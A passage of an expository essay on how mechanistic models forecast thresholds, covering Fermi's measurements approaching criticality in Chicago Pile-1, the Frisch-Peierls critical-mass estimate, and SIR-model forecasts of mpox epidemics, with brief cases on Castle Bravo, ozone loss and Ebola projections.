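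Because k calculated from four measured factors includes the errors in all four, Fermi also wanted to measure it directly. Uranium and pure graphite were too scarce for a huge pile, so he used the exponential experiment, which Esposito and Pisanti (2008) describe in *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile*. He built a column of the uranium and graphite lattice with a neutron source near the bottom and measured how quickly the neutron density fell with height. Some of the fall comes from leakage through the sides, which depends on the column's width. If the density falls more slowly than it would from leakage alone, the lattice is producing more neutrons than it absorbs.

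In a square column of width a, the density falls by a factor of e (about 2.72) over some distance b. These are related by

k − 1 = L² (2π²/a² − 1/b²)

where L measures how far neutrons drift between release and absorption. One of Fermi's test piles had an effective width of 256.9 cm. If k were exactly 1, b would be 57.8 cm. The measured distance was 62.7 cm, and with L² at 712 cm² the formula gives k = 1.032. The column itself was far too small to sustain a chain, but the measurement showed that a large enough pile of the same lattice would.

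Earlier measurements on Columbia's 1941 piles had shown that even an unlimited amount of the materials then available would not sustain a chain reaction, mainly because of impurities in the graphite. Better materials then raised k in steps.

| Pile | k at unlimited size |
|---|---|
| Early Columbia pile | about 0.87 |
| Later Columbia pile | 0.918 |
| Chicago, August 1942, very pure uranium oxide | 1.04 |
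| Oxide in Speer graphite | 1.032 |
| Oxide in purer AGOT graphite | 1.039 |
| Uranium metal in the best AGOT graphite | 1.07 |

The Columbia figures are from Reed, and the August 1942 figure is from Esposito and Pisanti. The last three figures come from Fermi's tests of materials for Chicago Pile-1, the first full-sized pile.

### Predicting the critical size

At k = 1.05, a pile can afford to lose only about 5% of its neutrons through its surface, which sets a minimum size. For a sphere the critical radius is

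R = πL/√(k − 1)

This formula has the same origin as the one in Szilard's draft on critical thickness. With L² at 700 cm², the critical radius R is 3.7 metres for k = 1.05 and 5.9 metres for k = 1.02. The second pile would need four times as much material, which is why small gains in purity mattered so much.

Fermi's group planned a rough sphere with the best materials in the middle. They built it inside a tent of rubberised balloon cloth so that, if k turned out too low, they could pump out the air, whose nitrogen absorbs neutrons. They didn't need to, and the pile became critical before the sphere was complete.

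Fermi later compared this result with the exponential experiments, weighting each lattice by its importance in the finished pile. His weighted average corresponds to a critical radius of 367 cm, while the pile's effective radius was 355 cm. The experiments' value of k was too low by only 0.003 or 0.004. Fermi worked out the weights after the pile was built, so the comparison tests the measurements but was not an advance prediction.

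The prediction came from measurements made as the pile grew. Uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron, so the pile had its own weak source of neutrons. By the chain formula from the first section, each source neutron leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons on average, so the inverse of the neutron count falls steadily to zero as k approaches 1. That falling line is much easier to extend than the curve of the count, which rises ever more steeply. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021) credits Fermi with establishing this method on the Chicago pile and notes that experimenters in Nevada still use a similar one.

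Fermi had to correct for the pile's growth, because a bigger pile contains more uranium and so more source neutrons. If k at unlimited size were exactly 1, the neutron count at the centre would rise with the square of the radius. He therefore divided the radius squared by the count. This ratio stays constant if k is 1 and falls to zero as a pile with a higher k approaches criticality.

| Layers built | Counts per minute | Effective radius (cm) | Radius² ÷ count |
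|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 128 | 390 |
| 23 | 119 | 187 | 294 |
| 33 | 345 | 248 | 178 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 308 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 332 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 344 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the readings at layers 33 and 45 reaches zero at about layer 53. The readings at 45 and 51 give layer 54, and those at 51 and 54 give layer 56, where the pile became critical. The early predictions erred on the safe side because they placed criticality sooner than it came. Before layer 56, the pile had produced no self-sustaining reaction, which would also have been true if the graphite had been too impure to work.

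As a precaution, the builders kept cadmium strips in the pile from well before layer 56 and removed them once a day to take a reading. They stopped building at layer 57. With all the cadmium out, the pile's k was about 1.0006. On 2 December 1942 they withdrew the last strip and the reaction became self-sustaining at 3:36 p.m., the accepted time according to the Atomic Archive. Wattenberg, who had worked with Fermi, called it "a quantitative experiment" in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (1993).

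### Why the crossing was slow

With k at 1.0006, each generation of neutrons is only 0.06% larger than the last, but a generation in a graphite pile can be as short as about a thousandth of a second, the time a neutron lasts before something absorbs it. The reaction doubled only about once a minute because fission releases some of its neutrons late. If it released them all at once, the reaction would have doubled every second or so and grown more than a quadrillionfold in a minute unless something stopped it.

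The difference comes from delayed neutrons. Some fission fragments release a neutron only after radioactive decay, seconds or even a minute later. Szilard and Zinn looked for such neutrons in 1939 by quickly removing the radium from their apparatus and watching a screen for 15 seconds. In 50 attempts they saw two pulses, which might have been due to chance.

Smyth reprints a much better measurement from May 1942. Snell, Nedzel and Ibser bombarded 106 pounds of uranium oxide with neutrons from Chicago's cyclotron, switched it off and filmed the dials of a neutron counter. The delayed neutrons fell into four groups, with half-lives from 2.5 to 57 seconds. They made up 1.0% ± 0.2% of fission neutrons, counting those delayed by at least a hundredth of a second.

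If 1% of neutrons are delayed, the prompt ones alone give the Chicago pile a k of 1.0006 × 0.99, or about 0.991. A chain of prompt neutrons therefore dies out, and the reaction can grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrive. The operators had minutes to push a cadmium strip back in. Fermi found it easy to hold the pile steady by moving a strip one or two centimetres every so often.

The delay no longer protects the pile once k is high enough for the prompt neutrons to sustain the chain by themselves. By the 1942 measurement, that happens at a k of about 1.01, which is also the maximum Smyth gives for a typical operating pile with all its controls removed. The modern figure for the delayed share of neutrons is nearer 0.65%, which lowers the threshold to about 1.0065. The measurement error didn't matter for a pile at 1.0006, but it would have removed the safety margin of one at 1.01.

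### The bomb estimate of 1940

In 1939, Otto Frisch thought a chain reaction was impossible, since otherwise uranium ore would not have survived. A year later, he and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees at the University of Birmingham, calculated what would happen in a bomb made from a lump of pure uranium-235. Their *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* first explains why a reaction that depends on slow neutrons makes a poor bomb. Each generation takes at least a ten-thousandth of a second, so the uranium would heat up, expand and let the neutrons escape after releasing about as much energy as ordinary explosives. In pure uranium-235, fast neutrons could sustain the reaction, which would grow by a factor of e every four billionths of a second.

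They then calculated a critical mass. The main input was the fission cross-section, which expresses the probability of fission as the target area of a nucleus. They assumed 10 barns (10⁻²³ square centimetres), so a neutron would travel 2.6 cm on average before splitting a nucleus. With 2.3 neutrons per fission and no scattering, the critical radius is 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 cm. A sphere of this size weighs about 600 grams. The modern figure is 46 kg, about 77 times as much.

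The main error was in the cross-section, which is about 1.2 barns. In their formula, the critical radius varies inversely with the cross-section and the mass varies with the cube of the radius, so an eightfold error in the cross-section changes the mass by a factor of about 500. Correcting this input alone would give a critical mass of roughly 300 kg, which is far too much. They had also ignored scattering, which deflects neutrons and keeps more of them inside the lump, and had assumed a lower density than the metal has. These two mistakes partly offset the error in the cross-section.

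Historians disagree about how excusable the 10-barn cross-section was. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) defends it as not unreasonable at the time. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) calls it invented, and twenty times the value known in 1940. The second view fits the record better, because Merle Tuve's measurements, published in 1939 in a paper that Frisch and Peierls knew, implied about 0.4 barns. James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, noticed the discrepancy and started a programme at Liverpool to measure the cross-section properly. The British government's MAUD Committee, which the memorandum had prompted, used the new results in its 1941 report.

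| Estimate | Fission cross-section (barns) | Neutrons per fission | Critical mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| MAUD "most likely", 1941 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| MAUD "pessimistic", 1941 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 43 |
| Los Alamos, April 1943 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 60 |
| Modern | 1.24 | 2.57 | 46 |

For a critical mass to exist, fast neutrons had to split uranium-235 readily and each fission had to release well over one neutron. The experiments of 1939 had established the second point. The cross-section did not have to be as large as 10 barns, because a smaller one makes the critical mass larger but still finite.

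Whether anyone could build the bomb depended on the critical mass, and Frisch and Peierls had a wide margin for error. An aircraft can carry 46 kg of uranium-235 as well as 600 grams, but producing 46 kg is much harder. Frisch and Peierls estimated that 100,000 separation tubes would yield 100 grams a day. At that rate, producing the 600 grams they thought necessary would take six days, but producing the actual critical mass of 46 kg would take 15 months. Ord finds that separating the isotopes eventually took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget.

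They were also lucky that Tuve's figure of 0.4 barns was wrong. With that figure, the formula Los Alamos used in 1943 gives a critical mass of around 500 kg, which might have put a wartime bomb out of reach. Nobody could rule this out from the memorandum alone. The British and Americans committed to the enormous cost of separation only after the Liverpool measurements had replaced the guess.

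## How transmission models anticipate an epidemic, with mpox as the test

Epidemiologists measure infections that already spread a little and calculate what would happen if contacts or immunity changed. They can't take away people's immunity to find out when an epidemic starts, whereas Fermi could measure a small pile and then enlarge it layer by layer. Mpox, formerly called monkeypox, is a good test of this method because researchers published conflicting forecasts for it in 1988 and 2020, before its first worldwide outbreak in 2022.

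### The threshold for an epidemic

The simplest epidemic model divides a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people, and is called the SIR model after their initials. Suppose each infectious person has c close contacts a day, each contact with a susceptible person passes on the infection with probability q, and people stay infectious for D days. If everyone else is susceptible, one patient infects on average

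R0 = c × q × D

other people. Five contacts a day, a 4% chance of transmission and ten infectious days give an R0 of 2.

Usually some people are already immune. If only a share s of the population is susceptible, only that share of contacts can lead to an infection, so R = R0 × s. In the SIR equations, which Brauer (2017), in *Mathematical epidemiology*, sets out, I infectious people cause R × I/D new infections a day while I/D of them recover. The daily change in the number of infectious people is therefore

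(I/D) × (R0 × s − 1)

This is positive when R0 × s is above 1 and negative when it is below. The threshold is s = 1/R0, so an epidemic cannot grow once the immune share of the population exceeds 1 − 1/R0. That immune share is 50% for an R0 of 2 and 75% for an R0 of 4.

A growing epidemic overshoots this threshold because many people are infectious when R reaches 1, and they go on infecting others while their numbers fall. *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme, 2025) gives the share s of an initially susceptible population that is never infected as the solution of s = e^(−R0(1 − s)). By this equation, the epidemic infects about 9% of people at an R0 of 1.05, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2.

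These formulas assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. For mpox in 2022, that assumption mattered more than any of the measured quantities.

### Ross's mosquitoes and the cost of delay

Ronald Ross, who showed in 1897 that mosquitoes transmit malaria, was the first to use a threshold of this kind for disease control. According to Brauer, people generally believed that malaria would persist as long as there were any mosquitoes. Ross himself had guessed in 1902 that halving the number of mosquitoes would cut the number of infected people to a quarter. But the model he published in 1908, after a visit to Mauritius, contained a critical density of mosquitoes below which transmission could not continue (Smith, Battle and colleagues, 2012, *Ross, Macdonald, and a Theory for the Dynamics and Control*).

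Malaria patients infect other people only through mosquitoes, so halving the number of mosquitoes per person halves the number that bite a patient and later bite someone else. If each malaria case leads to four more, killing slightly over three quarters of the mosquitoes is enough to end transmission. Brauer writes that field trials supported Ross's conclusion.

Ross also argued that the failure of a large mosquito-control trial at Mian-Mir in British India proved little, because mosquitoes fly in from outside and a trial has to clear a large enough area for long enough. He thought epidemics were complicated enough to need two methods of study. One starts from assumed causes, derives their consequences and compares them with the statistics, while the other starts from the statistics and works back to the causes.

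In 1927 William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick generalised the theory. MacTutor's *Contributions to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* reprints passages in which they describe a threshold population density. If the density slightly exceeds the threshold, the epidemic infects about twice the excess and leaves the number of susceptible people as far below the threshold as it started above it.

Suppose the threshold is 1,000 susceptible people per square kilometre. A district with 1,050 can expect about 100 infections per square kilometre when the disease arrives. If the disease doesn't arrive until the density reaches 1,100, the district can expect about 200. Kermack and McKendrick concluded that a longer wait makes the eventual epidemic worse, as long as the number of people keeps growing and the threshold stays the same. A district can therefore become more dangerous even while it records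 no cases. The conditions matter because a government that uses the delay to vaccinate people reduces the number who are susceptible.

Smallpox vaccination also protects against mpox, and routine vaccination ended around 1980 because smallpox had been eradicated. Every birth since then has added someone susceptible to both viruses.

### Measuring R from outbreaks that die out

The mpox virus circulates in African wildlife, probably in rodents and other small mammals. People catch it from animals and sometimes pass it to other people. The first known human case was a baby in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), in 1970.

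Ježek, Grab and colleagues (1988), in *Human monkeypox*, followed the close contacts of 245 patients in Zaire who had caught the virus from animals. Of the 2,278 contacts, 69 caught it in the first generation and 19 in the second, and there were five more cases in the third and fourth. Each case led to an average of 0.28 new cases in both the first generation (69/245) and the second (19/69). Because each generation was much smaller than the one before, every chain died out.

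The chain formula from the first section can estimate R from the average outbreak size, without the laborious work of tracing who infected whom. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, applied a version of this method to outbreaks in Zaire from 1980 to 1984. They estimated an R of 0.30, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.40, and full contact tracing gave the same result. Total case numbers are not enough to estimate R because they combine infections from animals with infections from people. When mpox incidence later rose twentyfold, the count alone could not show which kind had increased.

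Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith also estimated how unevenly patients spread the virus. Most infected nobody, and a few infected several people. Ignoring this variation makes the estimate of R look more certain than it is. In their simulations of 100 chains, a test for changes in R that assumed too little variation reported a false change 11% to 16% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Uneven spread also makes it harder for one case to start an epidemic. If a virus had an R of 2.13 and the number of infections per patient followed a Poisson distribution, about 17% of introductions would die out by chance. With the variation that Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found for mpox, just over half of patients would infect nobody and about 70% of introductions would die out. Three or four cases imported into a country could easily fail to start an epidemic even though R was far above 1.

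### Two forecasts from nearly the same data

*The transmission potential of monkeypox virus in human populations* (Fine, Jezek and colleagues, 1988) compared people in Zaire with and without smallpox vaccination scars and found that vaccination gave about 85% protection against mpox. The paper predicted that outbreaks would become larger and longer as this protection declined. But it concluded that the virus would not persist among humans even if nobody was vaccinated, which means its R0 was below 1. These findings supported the official recommendation to stop smallpox vaccination in areas where mpox occurred.

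This was a reasonable reading of household spread. *Monkeypox* (Banuet-Martinez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 7% of unvaccinated household contacts caught mpox in one study of the period, compared with 33% to 88% for smallpox. Ježek and colleagues similarly judged that person-to-person spread was not a significant health problem.

Grant, Nguyen and Breban (2020), in *Modelling human-to-human transmission of monkeypox*, reached the opposite conclusion from data for the same years. They took R as 0.32 and assumed that nearly everyone in Zaire had been vaccinated, so that 85% of the population was immune. The remaining 15% must then have accounted for all the spread, which gives

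R0 = 0.32 ÷ 0.15 = 2.13

On this estimate, R stays below 1 only while more than 53% of people are immune. A survey in 2011–12 found antibodies in 60%, which put R at 0.85. Grant and colleagues thought immunity might already have fallen to between 10% and 25% in countries where people have no natural exposure to related viruses. They estimated R there at 1.10 to 2.40 and warned that imported cases could make the disease endemic. They still thought a single imported case was unlikely to start an epidemic if hospitals isolated the patient and took strict precautions.

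Both groups accepted 85% vaccine protection, and R was low in both groups' data, so they differed mainly in how much of the low R they attributed to immunity. That depends on the share of people who were immune in the early 1980s, and the estimate of R0 is very sensitive to this share.

| Immune share, 1980–84 | R0 if R was 0.32 | Immunity needed to prevent an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 1.0 | none |
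| 76% | 1.3 | 25% |
| 80% | 1.6 | 38% |
| 85% | 2.1 | 53% |

If the vaccine protects 85% of recipients, the 1988 conclusion holds only if fewer than 80% of the people patients met had been vaccinated. Grant and colleagues assumed nearly 100%. *Role of community and sexual contacts as drivers of MPXV clade I* (Murayama, Asakura and colleagues, 2026) cites historical coverage of 89% to 97%, which would put R0 between 1.3 and 1.8. But children born after vaccination stopped were unvaccinated. If they made up a tenth of the population and coverage was 89% among everyone else, the immune share was 68% and R0 was almost exactly 1.

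Grant and colleagues gave uncertainty bounds of 1.46 to 2.67 for R0. Dividing the bounds on R, 0.22 and 0.40, by the same 15% gives these bounds. The range therefore leaves out the uncertainty in the immune share, which determines whether mpox could cause an epidemic.

Both forecasts were also based on transmission in Zaire, where people infected one another mainly within households. Neither covered what would happen if the virus reached people with very different contact patterns.

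### The outbreak of 2022

Before May 2022, countries outside the usual range of mpox had recorded up to about 100 imported human cases. Only three people, a health worker and two household members, had probably caught the virus from these patients. Then clusters appeared in several countries at once, mostly among men who have sex with men.

In *Heavy-tailed sexual contact networks and monkeypox epidemiology in the global outbreak, 2022*, Endo, Murayama and colleagues asked why an infection that had always died out was now spreading. They suspected that the contact network was the reason. Their main analysis used data up to 31 May 2022, when there were 728 confirmed and suspected cases in over 25 countries, and they submitted the first version on 12 June.

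Endo and colleagues took their contact data from Natsal, a set of British surveys of sexual behavior, and used responses from people aged 18 to 44. Among men with male partners, the number of partners had a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that most men reported few partners and a small number reported very many. According to the curve they fitted, the most active 1% of the men who had any partners in a three-week period had about 20 or more. They assumed that patients were infectious for that long. Nobody knew the chance of infecting a sexual partner, so they tried every value from 0 to 100%, with the chance of infecting an unvaccinated household member, about 10%, as a rough guide.

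In the model, R0 was above 1 among men who have sex with men for almost every assumed chance of infecting a partner. In the heterosexual network, it was below 1 unless nearly every partner caught the virus. Without interventions or changes in behavior, at least 10,000 further cases were almost certain among men who have sex with men, while the chance of that many in the heterosexual network was less than one in 100,000.

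By 10 August, there were more than 30,000 mpox cases in over 80 countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) reported that, among patients with available information, 98.7% were male and 97.2% identified as men who have sex with men. By December, cases outside the disease's usual geographic range had passed 80,000, according to Banuet-Martinez and colleagues.

Endo and colleagues also calculated how likely a single introduction was to lead to an outbreak of at least 728 cases, depending on who caught the virus and how.

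| Chance of infecting a sexual partner | Man who caught it from a male partner | Man who has sex with men and caught it another way | Random person who caught it non-sexually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.25% | 0.003% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 31% | 2.6% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 45% | 7.3% | 0.16% |

If an infected person had a 10% chance of infecting a partner, 100 random imports would have had only a 2% chance of producing an outbreak like that of 2022. Even at 50%, the chance would have been about 15%. The long run of harmless imports was therefore weak evidence of whether the virus could spread in this network, because the virus had probably never reached members with many partners. At the 10% value, one sexually acquired infection was a thousand times more dangerous than one random import, but both counted equally in the event record.

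The model relies on British surveys that included only 409 men with male partners, and Endo and colleagues applied these men's behavior to the whole world. They described their R0 values as qualitative. But later evidence supports the general explanation. *Transmission dynamics of the 2022 mpox epidemic in New York City* compared mpox genomes with the city's HIV transmission networks and found that the two viruses spread in similar clusters. The largest mpox clusters probably started before the city had identified its first dozen cases.

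### Why unequal contacts raise R0

A virus that spreads through partnerships reaches people with many partners first, and those people can then infect many others. Estimates based on the average number of partners in the population therefore understate how many people the early cases can infect.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 900 have one partner each during the infectious period and 100 have eleven each, for an average of two. But the 100 account for 1,100 of the 2,000 partner links, so someone infected through a partner has a 55% chance of being one of them. The average number of partners among newly infected people is 0.55 × 11 + 0.45 × 1 = 6.5. One of those partners was the source of the infection, which leaves 5.5 people to infect. If each partner has a 20% chance of catching the virus, R0 is 1.1. If everyone had exactly two partners, R0 would be 0.2.

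The general formula for the average number of partners of a person reached through a partnership is

m + v/m

where m is the mean number of partners and v is the variance. The virus and the average number of partners are the same in both versions of the example, but in the unequal group the variance of 9 adds 4.5 partners. This is why household data could not have revealed the danger. Ten per cent transmission to a few relatives gives an R well below 1, while ten per cent transmission to a heavy-tailed network of partners can give an R above 2.

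Unequal contacts also lower the number of infections it takes to stop growth. In the group of 1,000, people with only one partner can't pass the infection on, because that partner is the one who infected them. All further spread comes from the 100 people with more than one partner. R falls to 1 once about 9% of those 100 are immune, which is about nine people, or 0.9% of the whole group. If immunity were spread evenly across the group, it would take ten times as many immune people.

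Murayama, Pearson and colleagues (2022), in *Accumulation of immunity in heavy-tailed sexual contact networks shapes monkeypox outbreak sizes*, added this effect to the model based on the British survey data.

| Chance of infecting a partner | R0 | Share immune at peak if contacts were equal | Share immune at peak in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 55% | 0.15% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 78% | 0.43% |
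| 30% | 6.7 | 85% | 0.74% |

Real epidemics peaked in the same range. In most of the countries studied, growth stopped after reported cases reached between 0.13% and 0.39% of men who have sex with men, and in most US states between 0.14% and 0.65%. Under the standard formula, more than half of these men would have been infected before growth stopped.

Immunity may not have been the only cause of the epidemics' decline. Many men reported having fewer partners, and health services vaccinated those at highest risk. Murayama and colleagues found no clear link between vaccine doses and the size of the peak across US states, but states where the outbreak started later had smaller peaks, which might mean that warnings helped. The calculation also depends on most infections having been reported. It shows that the epidemics could have declined without any response, so a decline alone is poor evidence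 that a particular policy worked.

### What the 2020 forecast got right

Grant and colleagues were right about the most important point, that mpox could cause an epidemic far from its animal hosts despite a record of small outbreaks and failed imports. The 2022 outbreaks would have surprised anyone who relied on the 1988 forecast. *Estimating the relative importance of epidemiological and behavioural parameters* describes them as realising the epidemic potential found in earlier models.

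They did not anticipate the route. Their R of 1.10 to 2.40 applied to whole populations that mix evenly, and such an epidemic would have spread through households, schools and workplaces. In August 2022, Endo and colleagues warned that such spread could still be happening unnoticed, since a fast epidemic in one network can hide slower growth elsewhere. But if R through ordinary contact had been above 1, that spread would have kept growing after the epidemic in the sexual network declined. Murayama and colleagues (2026) write that nobody has observed sustained spread of the 2022 virus through community or heterosexual contact.

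Part of the explanation may be the virus itself, which has two main branches, clade I from Central Africa and clade II from West Africa. Grant and colleagues used data on clade I, while the 2022 outbreak came from clade IIb, a subtype of clade II. They had warned that R0 depends on the clade and on how a society is organised. The forecast was good enough to justify stockpiling vaccine in 2020, but health officials could not have used it to decide whom to vaccinate first.

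*Updating reproduction number estimates for mpox in the Democratic Republic of Congo* (Charniga, McCollum and colleagues, 2023) provides a different test, in the country where the original data were collected. The researchers took cases from Tshuapa province from 2013 to 2017 and grouped those that were close in time and place into 334 clusters. They estimated an R of 0.82, close to the 0.85 that Grant and colleagues had calculated for 2011–12.

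This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The clusters averaged 2.8 cases, which would give an R of 0.64 if surveillance had found every case. Charniga and colleagues assumed it had found one in four, and got values from 0.67 to 0.92 under other assumptions. Nearly half the patients with data had recently touched a wild animal, so some clusters may include several people infected by animals, which would make the estimate of R too high.

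The 60% immunity figure is also doubtful. In the survey it comes from, 96% of vaccinated people and 26% of unvaccinated people had antibodies, which averages to 60% only if nearly half of the people tested had been vaccinated. By 2012 vaccinated people were all in their thirties or older, and the DRC has a very young population, so the survey probably overstated immunity in the country as a whole.

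If a quarter of the population had been vaccinated and three quarters of those people were still protected, an R of 0.82 implies an R0 of about 1.0. Counting natural immunity among unvaccinated people raises the estimate to about 1.3. The true R0 for clade I spreading through ordinary contact may therefore lie between the two forecasts, close enough to 1 that neither group had good reason to be confident that it was above or below 1.

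### A second route across the threshold

In September 2023 a new subtype of mpox, clade Ib, began spreading from person to person in Kamituga, a gold-mining area in the eastern DRC. Many of the early patients were sex workers. The WHO declared an international emergency in August 2024. By then the older subtype, clade Ia, had been infecting people in the region for over 50 years without causing a large epidemic sustained by person-to-person spread alone.

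Murayama and colleagues (2026) modelled ordinary contact and commercial sex separately. They used a survey of everyday contacts in Zimbabwe, because none existed for the DRC, and fitted the model to the ages of clade Ia patients from 2011 to 2015. When they made the vaccinated generation about a decade older, the model also matched the ages of patients in 2024, which they had held back as a test.

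Starting from the R of 0.82 that Charniga and colleagues had measured, they calculated that ageing alone would raise R for clade Ia to 0.90 by 2024, because vaccinated people would make up a smaller share of the population. An outbreak that began with one animal infection would then average 10 cases, up from 5.6. In *Epidemiologic Quantities for Monkeypox Virus Clade I from Historical Data*, Marziano, Guzzetta and colleagues (2024) also estimated that R for clade I in the DRC was below 1 in the first half of 2024, though they treated South Kivu, the province that includes Kamituga, separately.

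At an R of 0.90, a small additional route is enough to start an epidemic.

| Place, clade Ib | R | Share of R due to sexual contact | R without sexual contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| North and South Kivu | about 1.5 | 42% | about 0.87 |
| Burundi | 1.08 | 16% | about 0.91 |

In Burundi, sexual contact accounted for less than a fifth of transmission, but in the model, the country falls below the epidemic threshold without it. Most patients seen by health workers there would have caught the virus through nonsexual contact, so the workers could not have identified the cause of the epidemic from the most common type of case.

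Murayama and colleagues could explain the spread of clade Ib without assuming a more transmissible virus, but they do not rule one out. They also note that sex workers may avoid reporting illness because of stigma and the risk of prosecution, in which case sexual transmission mattered more than the model estimated.

Mpox is still spreading. *Mpox after the emergency* (Sanicas, 2026) describes a new and more complex phase in the year after WHO ended its second mpox emergency. Between 6 July and 16 August 2026, 11 African countries recorded 1,153 confirmed cases, 785 of them in Madagascar, and seven deaths, according to WHO figures in allAfrica (2026).

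As of June 2025, nobody had confirmed sustained spread of clade Ib outside Africa, according to *Dynamic shift in the dominant transmission route of clade Ib monkeypox virus*. In late November 2026, the Pan American Health Organization warned that mpox cases in the Americas had been rising since late September, especially in Brazil, and that countries were detecting clade Ib more often (Jamaica Gleaner, *PAHO urges heightened surveillance as mpox cases rise in the Americas*, 2026). Such a return is consistent with the network model. When an epidemic peaks with under 1% of men infected, the peak depends on immunity among the few with the most partners, and that protection weakens as their immunity wanes or new men take their place.

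## How mechanistic forecasts go wrong

A forecaster can understand how a process works and still be badly wrong about what it will do. Frisch and Peierls had the right mechanism for a bomb but used an inaccurate value for one cross-section, and Grant and colleagues predicted an mpox epidemic but not its route. Other forecasts have failed because the model left out a process, a process behaved differently in a place nobody had studied, or people acted on the warning.

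### Castle Bravo and the missing reaction

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its yield was 15 megatons (equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT). The calculated yield was roughly half that according to *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024), and five to six megatons according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

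The bomb's fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which turns into tritium when it absorbs a neutron. The tritium then fuses readily with deuterium. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which a fast neutron can break into tritium, a helium nucleus and a slower neutron that can make more tritium from lithium-6. The usual story, which Ord repeats in his study of the bomb's development, is that the designers treated lithium-7 as inert.

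The story is plausible because physicists had underestimated the reaction. A paper published on the day of the test put one branch of it at 50 millibarns (thousandths of a barn). By July, Los Alamos had raised its estimate for tritium production from lithium-7. The new figure was 325 millibarns, close to the modern value of 302.

But Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, call the explanation false. When the laboratory simulated Bravo with modern codes, the lithium-7 reactions added little to the yield. They asked the Livermore laboratory to check, and Livermore's own codes gave similar results. The detailed calculations are in an internal report that is hard for outsiders to examine, but agreement between two laboratories is better evidence than an untested explanation. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers misjudged how the bomb's materials behave under extreme heat and pressure,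 but they say the real reason may never be fully understood.

Bravo shows that experts in a mature science can be wrong by a factor of two or three even when a great deal is at stake, but it doesn't show which part of their forecast was wrong. People found a real error in the inputs and assumed it explained the surprise, without calculating whether the error was large enough to do so.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is a clearer case of a missing process. Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat through the ground that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its actual age. Philip England and colleagues argued in 2007 that his main mistake was to assume a rigid Earth, which his former assistant John Perry had pointed out in 1895. If the interior can flow, it keeps bringing heat up from below, and the same measurements allow an age of two or three billion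 years. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, instead blame radioactivity, a source of heat unknown when Kelvin made the calculation. This explanation has the same weakness as the lithium story. England and colleagues argued that adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's rigid Earth would have changed his answer very little.

### Ozone loss in an unexpected place

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. CFCs are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can then go through a two-step cycle:

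Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The cycle destroys an ozone molecule and releases the chlorine atom to start again. A common estimate is that one atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound. By the chain formula from the first section, that corresponds to a k of 0.99999, so the chain is subcritical even though it destroys so much ozone.

The second step needs free oxygen atoms, which are plentiful only high in the stratosphere. Modellers therefore expected the largest proportional losses at around 40 kilometres, and a slow decline in total ozone worldwide. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 7%, and in 1979 it raised the estimate to about 16%. By 1984, after chemists had remeasured several reaction rates, its estimate had fallen to 2% to 4%.

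In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station at Halley Bay had been falling steeply every spring. The October level had dropped by about a third since the 1960s. Most of the missing ozone was in the lower stratosphere, where the chlorine cycle proposed in 1974 should have destroyed little of it.

Chlorine in the lower stratosphere is mostly tied up in two compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, that do not destroy ozone. As gases they hardly react with each other. But in the Antarctic winter the stratosphere gets colder than about −78 °C, and thin clouds form. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that the two compounds react on the surfaces of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas, which sunlight splits into atoms in spring. Chemists then found another ozone-destroying cycle,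 in which chlorine monoxide molecules react with each other and no free oxygen atoms are needed. In 1987 instruments on research aircraft flown into the ozone hole measured low ozone where chlorine monoxide was high.

Molina and Rowland were right that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone repeatedly. The forecasts failed because modellers applied the chemistry of gases to the Antarctic stratosphere, where much of the chemistry happens on solid surfaces. Better measurements of the known reactions could not have revealed this error, and in the early 1980s they were lowering the predicted ozone loss while the ozone hole was opening.

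The forecast was still good enough to act on, because the remedy, releasing less chlorine, was the same wherever the damage occurred. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production.

### Ebola and a forecast that people acted on

In September 2014, as Ebola spread quickly in West Africa, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015 if there were no further intervention or changes in people's behavior. The CDC assumed that there were 2.5 actual cases for every reported one, which brought the projected total to about 1.4 million.

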